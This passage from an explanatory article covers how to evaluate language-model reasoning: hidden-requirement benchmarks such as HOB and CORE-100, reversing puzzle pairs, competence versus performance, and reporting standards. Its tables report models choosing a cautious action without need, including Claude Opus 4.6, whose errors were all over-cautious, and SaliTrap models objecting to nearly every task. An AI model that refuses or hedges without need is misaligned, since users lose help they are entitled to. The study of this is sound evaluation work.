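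GPT-OSS-120B favored driving throughout, even though the requirement lowered its score by only 2.5 on average, compared with 10.1 for Qwen3-4B. That was enough because GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, even to get coffee 10 meters away.

Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement shifts the decision but does not determine it. They cite the nearly identical shapes of the car-wash and coffee curves, which have correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. But correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether they are equally steep, so even an almost flat car-wash curve could correlate highly with the coffee curve. The distances at which six models switched from walking to driving are more direct evidence.

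The models also had no chance to reason, because the researchers took these scores from the probabilities right after the word "Final". GPT-OSS-20B favored walking to get coffee even when it was 100 kilometers away, which suggests a general preference for the word "walk" in this setup. Written replies can also differ. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of ten runs.

### Which hidden requirements models miss

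To measure how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In 142 of them, a hidden requirement rules out the tempting choice. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and another model graded the replies. Accuracy on the 142 prompts averaged 84.2 percent but depended heavily on the kind of requirement. The last two columns below come from CORE-100, the set of paired questions mentioned above.

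| Hidden requirement | Example | HOB accuracy | CORE-100: p_A | CORE-100: p_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tire can't be driven | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| The place must offer the service | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
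| A step or time window must fit | The store must be open | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Twelve of the 14 models had the most trouble when an object had to be present. In 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 percent as the tempting detail became weaker, for example when the car wash was 2 miles away instead of 50 meters.

HOB also included 141 rewrites without the requirement. Average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9 percent, which suggests that some models favored the cautious action by default. But the rewrites changed too many other details to prove this. The gift-card version of the car-wash prompt also dropped a road trip and added a friend's birthday. Of 100 pairs that the researchers checked, only four were similar enough for a fair comparison.

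### One hundred pairs that differ by a small edit

CORE-100 addressed this problem with pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which is light enough to carry. Five people rated each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A pair stayed only if at least four of the five agreed on the preferred action for each version, and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. In July 2026, ten models each answered both versions of the remaining 100 pairs seven times, choosing between two lettered options.

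| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the ten models when the requirement applied, but only the fourth-best selectivity. All ten models chose the cautious action without need more often than they missed a requirement. When that happens, the one-sided score is always too flattering, because

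p_A − balanced accuracy = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

For GPT-5.4 the difference is ½ × (0.31 − 0.08), or about 11 percentage points.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and by less than the margin of error. The human figure is also inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. People who answer quickly and without training do worse. When Wunderlich had a survey firm ask 10,000 people the car-wash question, 71.5 percent chose driving.

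The two kinds of error in CORE-100 aren't equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, but someone who drives 50 meters for a gift card still gets the card. The right answer to the second version depends on what most people prefer rather than on the facts, so a high p_R may partly reflect a different preference. Relational puzzles avoid this problem because the facts can determine the answer to both versions.

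The most common choice in each version gives four possible outcomes for a pair:

| Model | Both right | Cautious both times | Easy both times | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 39 | 19 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6's errors were all too cautious, while Llama 4 Scout was sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. GPT-5.4's eight misses are consistent with its results for each type of requirement. It chose the cautious action in 47 percent of replies when the requirement was that an object be present, and in every reply for the other four types.

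### Prompts that seem to repair the answer

A prompt that makes a model more cautious on every question will look like an improvement if it is tested only on questions where caution is right. Li and colleagues therefore tested several added instructions on both versions of each CORE-100 pair. Because of rounding, changes in S may differ by 0.001 from the values calculated from the other two columns.

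| Model | Added instruction | Change in p_A | Change in p_R | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | List the conditions that the goal depends on | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Break the goal into steps or resources | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Break the goal into steps or resources | −0.054 | +0.002 | −0.056 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Imagine that the main resource or place were missing | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |

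The main analysis tested three instructions on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations, shown in the second row of the table, improved selectivity by more than chance could explain after correcting for the number of comparisons. The instruction in the last row, tested separately, barely changed DeepSeek R1's one-sided score but made the model far more likely to act on requirements that weren't there.

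On HOB, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. On CORE-100, it didn't improve selectivity, and the small loss could be due to chance once the correction is applied. Extra caution can't explain why the results differ, because GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of HOB prompt, by 10.6 points on those with a requirement and 12.1 points on those without one. The two tests also use different pairs, answer formats and scoring, any of which could be responsible.

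Llama 4 Scout's result on HOB is easier to interpret. The same instruction raised its total score by 6.6 points, but the whole gain came from prompts without a hidden requirement. On prompts with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent.

Two small studies show how much a prompt can change the answer to a single question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question about a car wash 100 meters away, using six prompts, some of which told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) then tested the same four steps on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching product.

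| Model | Prompt | Chose driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Question alone | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and four steps | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, four steps and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these and background on a recent road trip | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and four steps | 100 of 100 |
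| Sonnet 4.6 | Four steps inside the long prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Four steps inside the long prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The step that names the task seems to matter most. With the role and four steps, Sonnet 4.5 described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. The long prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, which probably made Sonnet 4.6 answer before reasoning. In one reply from a separate trial, Sonnet 4.6 began with "Short answer: Walk" and ended by recommending driving.

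But Jo never asked a reversed version, so the results can't show how much of the improvement was a general push toward driving. Facts about a Honda parked in the driveway could push a model that way. This is a real concern because in the second study, Sonnet 4.6 chose driving six times with the second user profile, but a search of those replies found only two that mentioned that the car had to be there. Asking about the gift card under the same prompts would have taken only a few hundred more replies.

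### Building reversing pairs for relational puzzles

Changing one word in a relational puzzle does not always reverse the answer. In the puzzle about the bell, the vote and the speech, changing one "before" to "after" makes the answer impossible to determine. This pair can test whether a model will answer "cannot be determined", but not whether it favors "before" or "after".

These three pairs do reverse the answer with one small edit:

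| Type | Facts, with the edit in brackets | Question | Right answer before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Nora is Paul's mother. Paul is Lily's father [brother]. | Is Nora Lily's mother or her grandmother? | grandmother, then mother |
| Compass | The mill is 2 km east of the church. The inn is 3 km [1 km] east of the church. | Is the mill east or west of the inn? | west, then east |
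| Time | The vote came before the speech, and the speech came before the toast. The bell rang at the same moment as the vote [toast]. | Did the bell ring before or after the speech? | before, then after |

The instruction for the kinship pair has to say that siblings share both parents. In all three pairs, the wording also suggests an answer that is right in only one version. The facts contain the words "mother" and "east", and they mention the bell last, so a model that follows the order of telling would say "after". The two answers to each pair can therefore reveal more than whether the model was right:

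| Outcome | Kinship | Compass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | grandmother, mother: the answer follows the edit | west, east: the answer follows the edit | before, after: the answer follows the edit |
| Only the first right | grandmother, grandmother: the model may expect every such puzzle to span three generations | west, west: it may avoid the word in the facts | before, before: it may favor "before" by habit |
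| Only the second right | mother, mother: it may be repeating a word from the facts | east, east: it may be repeating a word from the facts | after, after: it may be following the order of telling |
| Both wrong | mother, grandmother: the answer key or the order of the options may be wrong | east, west: it probably said where the inn is from the mill | after, before: it probably said when the speech came relative to the bell |

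Two wrong answers to the compass or time pair suggest that the model combined the facts correctly and then gave the converse of the relation in question. One pair could still mislead, since a model that guesses at random will produce each outcome a quarter of the time. A tester needs a few dozen pairs of each type, with the order of the versions and the options varied.

An edited puzzle can also still be solvable by a shortcut. Suppose the well is north of the barn, the barn is east of the gate, and the question is whether the well is north-east or south-east of the gate. Changing "north" to "south" changes the answer to south-east, but a model could get both versions right by copying that word and ignoring the barn's position. A second pair that changes "east" to "west", with all four diagonal directions as options, would expose this shortcut.

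Each version needs its own answer key, even if a model does the grading. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a single set of grading notes that described the hidden requirement, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the requirement. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the reply, it graded all 480 replies correctly.

### What the pairs add to two separate scores

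For a relational pair, p_A is the share of replies that give a particular answer when it is right, and p_R is the share that give the same answer after the edit makes it wrong. With two possible answers, selectivity also equals the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. A model that always gives the converse in the compass pair therefore has a selectivity of −1. A selectivity near 0 could come from a fixed habit or from guessing, which is a good reason to publish all four counts.

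The share of pairs with both answers right is often called consistency. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) worked out how much consistency can vary at a given accuracy. For example, a model that gets 150 of the 200 puzzles in 100 pairs right has an accuracy of 75 percent, but it may have both answers right in as few as 50 pairs or as many as 75.

Paired scores are sometimes much more informative than average accuracy. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested whether models could pick the currently valid value in a conversation. A small Qwen model answered 43.4 percent of single items correctly but got both halves right in only 2.7 percent of pairs. If its errors had been unrelated and the halves equally hard, we would expect it to get both halves right in about 19 percent of pairs.

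Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found the opposite with pairs of film reviews and short statements. The share of pairs with both answers right was always within 0.8 points of the product of the two separate accuracies, so they concluded that this share added little. Results on CORE-100 show both patterns. GPT-5.4 got 63 pairs right, close to the product of about 64 percent. Llama 4 Scout got only 41 right, compared with a product of 49 percent, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a pair.

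Selectivity requires only the separate scores on the two versions, but a tester still has to ask the reversed version to get the second score.

Pairs that keep the answer the same test whether a model answers consistently when the wording changes. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described people standing in a line and asked yes-or-no questions about who was in front of whom. The second version turned statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled them. A model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent on such pairs. In one round with 8 to 32 people, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions at least 91 percent of the time but was right only about half the time.

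Same-answer pairs can expose unstable answers that a reversing pair might miss. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0 percent on the original versions and 72.0 percent on the rewritten ones, but it got exactly one version right in 32.9 percent of pairs. These puzzles described lines of up to 1,024 people and the model barely reasoned, so short puzzles should produce less of this instability. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored above 99 percent on both versions.

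A tester can combine the two kinds of pair by asking three versions of each puzzle. For the bell puzzle, the reworded version could state that the speech came after the vote and the toast came after the speech. A model that works out the order will answer "before" to both the original and the reworded version, and "after" to the version in which the bell rang with the toast.

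## Deciding whether a failure lies in the way of asking or in the model

A model that gets both halves of a pair wrong may be unable to solve the puzzle, or it may have misread the question, run out of tokens while reasoning, or answered in a form that the grader couldn't use. To tell these apart, a tester needs to define clearly what counts as having the capability and rule out the other explanations in a fixed order.

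### What it means to have a capability

Psychologists faced this problem with babies and animals long before language models existed. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows their distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when asked to show it). When researchers show babies objects, the babies stare longer at those floating in the air than at those resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor motor control hides this expectation when they drop their favorite toys.

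A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. To remove that obstacle, researchers taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

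Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers usually ask whether a language model can score well without the competence being tested, but seldom whether it can have that competence and still score badly. A competent model can fail because of task demands unrelated to that competence, too little computation before the answer, or interference from another process inside the model.

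Their main example of an irrelevant demand comes from Hu and Frank (2024). One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results because the first also requires the model to judge sentences. A kinship test makes a similar demand if the model has to guess which terms the grader accepts. For Gemma 4 31B, most of the gap Pashby measured between ordinary and invented words disappeared once the prompt listed those terms.

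Researchers can disagree about which of a task's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, which ask what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Webb and colleagues found that models did as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, saw scores fall and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability. In a relational puzzle, working out the converse of a relation is clearly part of the ability, but knowing that the grader wants "aunt" rather than "auntie" clearly isn't. The tester should decide which demands are part of the ability before seeing any results.

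Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model is an agent. By "model" they mean only the trained network, and they treat the sampling settings, hidden instructions and other software around it as background conditions. On this view, a failure that disappears when the tester raises the token limit came from the background conditions.

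Saying that a model solves a puzzle reliably requires a numerical threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by P(q), the probability that a model solves problem q within a given computing budget. If P(q) is below a tiny threshold ε, success is practically impossible, and if it is above a higher threshold δ, the model has the capability. A tester might set δ at 0.9 for kinship puzzles. A model that solves one puzzle in 2 of 20 runs is far below that threshold, and someone guessing among fifteen terms would do at least as well 39 percent of the time. If the model succeeds in half of the runs, the puzzle belongs to neither group, and the report should give the success rate.

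One failed puzzle is not enough for a diagnosis, because random variation, ambiguous wording or a parsing error may have caused the failure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar problems.

### Seven checks on an invented result

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives a model 210 kinship puzzles, each with two or three facts and a question of the form "What is Rosa to Jan?" The model must answer with one term, with reasoning turned off. It gets 115 right, or 55 percent. The table shows seven checks applied to this result.

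| Check | What the tester finds or changes | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 210 puzzles, answer-only | 115 | 95 |
| 1. Answer key | Ten faulty puzzles removed | 112 | 88 |
| 2. Invalid outputs | Eighteen right answers regraded | 130 | 70 |
| 3. Component skills | Separate questions, no change to the score | 130 | 70 |
| 4. Reasoning | Up to 2,000 tokens allowed | 168 | 32 |
| 5. Wording | "Complete the sentence: Rosa is Jan's …" | 184 | 16 |
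| 6. Format-only examples | Three trivial solved questions added | 185 | 15 |
| 7. Fresh paired puzzles | 100 new pairs, prompt from check 5 | 181 | 19 |

The tester checks the answer key first because an error there would distort every later check. A solver and two human readers find ten puzzles with a second valid answer, such as "mother-in-law" where the key has "mother". The model was marked wrong on seven of these and right on three. The tester removes all ten, because removing only the seven would raise the score unfairly.

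Of the 88 remaining errors, 30 contain no accepted term. Eighteen of those give the right relation in a form the grader rejected, such as "auntie", and now count as right. The other twelve are incomplete, such as "grandchild", and still count as wrong under a rule the tester set before the run. Reading some valid replies also helps. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts can hold information about a model's capabilities even when its benchmark score is near the maximum. In some domains, that information was in the reasoning and tool use but not in the messages.

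For the 70 puzzles the model still gets wrong, the tester asks about each step separately: the converse of a fact, the result of combining two facts, and the term that fits the person's sex. The model gets every step right for 58 of these puzzles. For the other 12, it gets the term for a grandparent's sister or brother wrong. Correct answers to these questions don't prove that the model has everything it needs to solve the puzzle, because the questions may leave out the difficult step, as the control questions for the sibling problem left out the converse.

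In the fourth check, the tester allows reasoning and reruns all 200 puzzles. The model now solves 44 that it had missed and misses 6 that it had solved. Rerunning only the failures would hide those losses and overstate the gains. If a model solves some puzzles half the time by chance, about half of its failures on them will disappear in a second run even if the tester changes nothing.

The tester also has to check whether any replies hit the token limit. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3.2 solved none of five hard logic puzzles of a sudoku-like type called Solo, with replies averaging exactly 65,536 tokens. That is 2¹⁶, so all five replies probably hit a limit, and we can't tell from these failures whether the model could have finished. The model also failed five hard puzzles of another type, Tents, but those replies averaged 28,922 tokens, so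 at most two of them can have reached the same limit. On Solo, it failed all five "easy" puzzles but solved all five "normal" ones, which is hard to explain as a missing ability.

In the invented test, rewording the question corrects the model's answers to 18 more puzzles and makes 2 correct answers wrong. In 14 of the 18, the model had given Jan's relation to Rosa instead of Rosa's relation to Jan. Adding examples that show only the answer format then corrects 3 answers and makes 2 wrong, which could easily be chance. The instruction was evidently complete without the examples, so the tester leaves them out. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that strong models gained almost nothing from examples once the grader read their answers correctly.

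The tester has adjusted the prompt several times while looking at the same 200 puzzles, so the score of 184 may overstate the model's accuracy. The last check uses 100 new pairs of puzzles in which one small edit reverses the answer. With the original prompt and the corrected grader, the model solves 126 of these 200 new puzzles (63 percent) and both puzzles in 40 pairs. With the repaired prompt, it solves 181 (90.5 percent) and both puzzles in 84 pairs. If the repaired prompt had only pushed the model toward more distant relatives, it would have helped with one puzzle in each pair and hurt with the other.

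Eleven of the 19 remaining errors involve great-aunts and great-uncles, although only 14 of the 200 puzzles do. The tester writes 60 more puzzles of this type and tries six prompts, including one that lists all the terms and one that accepts "grandmother's sister" as an answer. With the best prompt, the model solves 15 of the 60. The model may therefore lack the ability to work out these relationships, which is a much narrower problem than the original score of 55 percent suggested.

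The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning and how much from wording. If the tester had reworded the question first, the new wording might have fixed more of the failures and reasoning fewer. Testing the new wording with reasoning off would fill in the missing combination.

### Knowing a fact and noticing that it matters

SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 trap questions from Wu and colleagues, is a large attempt to separate the two kinds of failure. In one question, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel, and what the trips will cost. Some replies pointed out that the sand would run straight out, but calculated the trips anyway.

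For every such reply from four models, the researchers prompted the model again in three ways. They hinted that the task might contain an impossible premise, said that it did contain one, or dropped the task and asked only whether the underlying claim was possible. The table shows how often the models then properly rejected the premise. The last column, calculated from the benchmark results, gives the share of each model's unsuccessful replies that this experiment covered.

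| Model | Hint | Announcement | Claim alone | Share of failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 21% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but that the prompts failed to elicit it. This is convincing for the replies they retested, but those replies had already mentioned the problem, so there was little doubt that the models had the knowledge. The experiment leaves out replies in which the model did not detect any problem, and it covers less than a quarter of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1.

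The new prompts also remove part of the task. A model told that a premise is impossible only has to find it, and a model given the claim alone doesn't even have to do that. Noticing the problem without help is a large part of what SaliTrap tests. Likewise, a model that confirms that Alice is her brother's sister may still fail to count her in the sibling problem.

The same researchers got better evidence from another experiment, in which they put a general instruction before every question to check whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible. GLM-5.1's rate of avoiding the traps rose from 25.9 to 57.4 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 percent. The instruction didn't identify the problem in any particular question, so the models had to find it themselves.

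But SaliTrap contains no task on which objecting would be wrong. With the instruction, GLM-5.1's outright failures fell from 27.1 to 0.4 percent, so it raised some objection in nearly every reply. Either careful checking or indiscriminate objection would produce that result. Adding a version of each question with a workable tool, such as a bucket in place of the funnel, would distinguish the two. Without that test, SaliTrap supports the conclusion that some of these failures are elicitation failures, but not that all of them are.

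### Relational structure inside open models

A model's internal states might show that it has an ability even when its replies don't. Qin and colleagues looked for such evidence in the eleven open models they had tested on two-fact puzzles. As a model reads a text, it produces lists of numbers, called vectors, for each word. The researchers recorded these vectors for a prompt in which Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol, and for another prompt with Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same roles. Then they replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" and asked the model about the family.

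After the transplant, the models answered as if Alice were Eve's mother and Carol were Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family. If the models had attached the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, they should have answered that Daisy was her mother. They apparently store the pattern of relations separately from the names, which helps explain how they can solve puzzles with random three-letter names.

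The researchers used another transplant to test when the models combine the facts. They replaced the vectors for the last person with those from a prompt that had a different first fact. If a model had already worked out that person's relation to Alice while reading the facts, its answer should have changed to match the other prompt. It mostly didn't, which suggests that the models store each fact as a separate link and combine the links once they receive the question. There were exceptions, especially in family puzzles.

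The researchers could also edit one direction of a relation without changing the other. After one edit, models still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. A model can therefore get the converse wrong even if it has stored the original fact correctly.

When a model fails an easy puzzle with new names, these results make it less likely that the reason is that it lacks a general method for such puzzles. They are weak evidence about failures on harder puzzles, because the pattern appeared only where a model could already do the task, and every puzzle had two facts. Researchers could take a puzzle that a model solves in one wording but not in another, and copy the model's internal states from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. If the answer became right, the model had probably gone wrong while reading the facts rather than while combining them.

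### Tracking several possible relations at once

The failures most likely to reflect a real limit in the model are on puzzles where no single chain of facts gives the answer. In the earlier puzzle about a rehearsal, a dinner and a party, the facts left three of Allen's relations possible: the rehearsal could be before the party, meet it or overlap it. If the rehearsal also overlaps a speech that takes place during the party, those two facts alone allow the rehearsal to overlap the party, start with it or take place during it. Only "overlaps" is on both lists, so that is the answer.

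Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, tested this with puzzles about regions of space and periods of time. The prompt included the full composition table, and each puzzle had exactly one right answer. These are the results for o3-mini, with 50 puzzles per cell:

| Chains of facts | Steps in each | Facts, at most | Regions | Periods of time |
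|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 68% | 56% |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 48% | 44% |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 30% | 30% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time for regions and about 8 percent for periods of time. Puzzle length can't explain the whole decline. For both regions and periods, o3-mini scored 22 points lower on two chains of five steps than on one chain of nine, though both puzzles contain about the same number of facts.

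Some of the seven checks suggest a missing capability. The puzzles have unique answers, o3-mini could reason before answering, and it handled single chains well in the same format. But the researchers tested the reasoning models in only one format, which was unusual. The relations appeared as numbers (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and the model had to reply with a number. Such codes can represent a list of relations as a sum, so 7 would mean 1, 2 or 4. Finding the relations that two lists share then requires unpacking the sums, which matters little with one chain but a great deal with three.

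A model's written reasoning can also help show where a failure lies. Two smaller open models, versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, found a rapidly shrinking share of the chains as the number of chains grew. The smaller of the two also wrote less on puzzles with more chains. Prompting the model to list every chain before answering would show whether it couldn't find them or stopped looking too early. Khalid and colleagues could see only summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, but some showed similar behavior.

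The researchers warn that newer models may soon make their conclusions obsolete. The closest recent evidence is Cohn and Blackwell's QSTRBench, on which GPT-5.2 scored about 92 percent. The benchmark's composition questions often have several possible relations as the answer, so GPT-5.2 can usually list the possibilities that follow from two facts. But these questions don't require the model to compare the lists from several chains. A tester could check whether current models can make that comparison by starting with the rehearsal puzzle in ordinary words and adding one chain at a time.

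### Comparing models with people

Unequal test conditions can also make a model look worse or better than people. Dentella and colleagues reported in 2024 that people understood short English statements better than language models did. In one of their puzzles, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed both of them, and the question was whether anyone had kissed Mary. The expected answer was "no", although the statements don't rule out that someone had.

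In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to 120 people, only half of whom could reread the statements while answering. The scores for the two models come from a preprint of the study, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
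| People in the original study | 90% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B | 76% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |

People beat GPT-4 and Falcon when they could reread, but lost to both when they couldn't. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the condition without rereading because it is closer to how people normally take in language. But a model can refer back to the whole prompt, and Oh and Linzen (2026) describe models' short-term memory for earlier words as nearly perfect, so people taking a puzzle test should be able to reread too. With rereading allowed, the original ranking of people above GPT-4 and Falcon holds, though the newer o1-mini and GPT-5 beat people whether or not they can reread.

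The original study also counted two trivial questions, such as whether a red door is red, in people's scores. Rakshit and colleagues use this to explain why their own participants did worse even with rereading. But these questions made up only 5 percent of the trials, so including them would raise their participants' score from 85.2 percent to at most 85.9, and most of the difference must have another cause.

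Grading had a larger effect. For one puzzle, a model replied that the facts didn't show whether Molly had hugged John, and the original graders marked this as wrong because the answer key had "no". Rakshit and colleagues had people regrade 840 such written replies, with at least five judges for each puzzle. They changed a grade only if at least 80 percent of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 grades from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points. For another 38 percent of the replies, the judges didn't agree enough to settle the grade.

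Practice can distort a comparison too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than models on complicated nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people. Fatigue can favor the models instead, because software can repeat a task many times without getting tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out.

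A claim that a puzzle is easy for people needs results from actual people who saw the same text, instructions and answer options. Without those results, researchers may compare models with an ideal person who never makes mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring others against an inflated picture of human ability.

### Whether every failure can be blamed on the prompt

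A verdict that a model lacks a capability is provisional, because a new prompt could always overturn it. The same is true of the verdict on Nim Chimpsky, whose teachers might have found a better method. But failure to find a working prompt still counts as evidence if the search was thorough and fair, and a tester can ensure this by deciding the extent of the search in advance. For example, four wordings, each with reasoning on and off, and with and without format-only examples, make 16 conditions. If the model fails in all of them, the tester reports that result and stops searching.

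Researchers should put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each model they compare. The final prompts can differ, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. They can use the prompt that worked best for each model on a set of practice puzzles, as long as they tried the same prompts on every model.

The final score should come from puzzles that were not used to choose the prompt. Suppose a model's true score is 60 percent with each of 20 prompts. On 100 puzzles, the standard error is about 5 points, and if the results vary independently, the best of the 20 scores will be about 69 percent on average. On new puzzles, the prompt that produced it will average 60 percent. A tester who keeps trying prompts on the same puzzles and reports only the best result will nearly always find an "elicitation failure", even where there is none.

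A prompt also shouldn't help the model too much. A fair prompt is one the tester could have written without knowing the answer to the particular puzzle, and it stays the same for every puzzle of that type. "Say what the first person is to the second" is fair, but "Remember that Alice is also a sister" is not, because it supplies the step the model missed.

### Failures that users meet

A user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot isn't helped by the fact that another prompt would have worked. Users generally ask once, in their own words, and don't know which replies need a second try. For example, someone who plans to carry sand in a funnel won't warn the model that the plan may be impossible.

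Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what a user can do with it. They also stress ecological validity, or how closely a test matches actual use. By that standard, testers who want to know how well a product serves its users should use the zero-shot score with ordinary wording and default settings, not the score after seven repairs. In the invented example, the 63 percent score describes a product that demands a one-term answer and allows no reasoning. If the product reasons by default, the tester should instead run the original wording with reasoning on.

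The diagnosis still matters because it affects which fix will work. If the failure lies in the way of asking, a developer can fix it by changing the default prompt, the reasoning budget or the answer format. If the model can't name great-aunts under any prompt, the developer needs further training, a different model or a program that composes the relations.

### How to word a finding and what to report

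A finding should name the conditions under which it holds. These examples use the invented results and, in the third row, Khalid and colleagues' real ones:

| Situation | Wording |
|---|---|
| Mostly elicitation failure | The model solved 63 percent of 200 new puzzles when it had to answer at once and 90.5 percent with a clearer question and up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Most of its failures under the first prompt came from the way of asking. |
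| Candidate for a missing capability | Under six prompts, the model never identified more than 15 of 60 great-aunts and great-uncles. No tested prompt made it reliable on this relation. |
| Cause still open | o3-mini's accuracy on regions fell from 90 to 30 percent as the number of nine-step chains rose from one to three. The test used one numerical format, so the format may have contributed. |
| Advice to users | With the short prompt and reasoning off, expect more than one wrong answer in three. |

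"The model can't reason about families" fits none of these results. A reader can check a narrower claim only if the report states:

- the exact model version, the date of the test and any system prompt or tools
- the full text of every prompt, including answer options and examples
- the reasoning setting, token limit and temperature, and how many replies hit the limit
- the source of the puzzles, the conventions they rely on, who or what checked the key, and how many puzzles the tester removed and why
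- the grading rule, the number of replies without a usable answer, and the score with and without them
- the guess rate and the score from always giving the most common answer
- the number of puzzles, wordings and runs, with a separate result and interval for each condition
- every prompt that the tester tried, including the unsuccessful ones, and which puzzles served to choose between them
- all four outcome counts for paired puzzles
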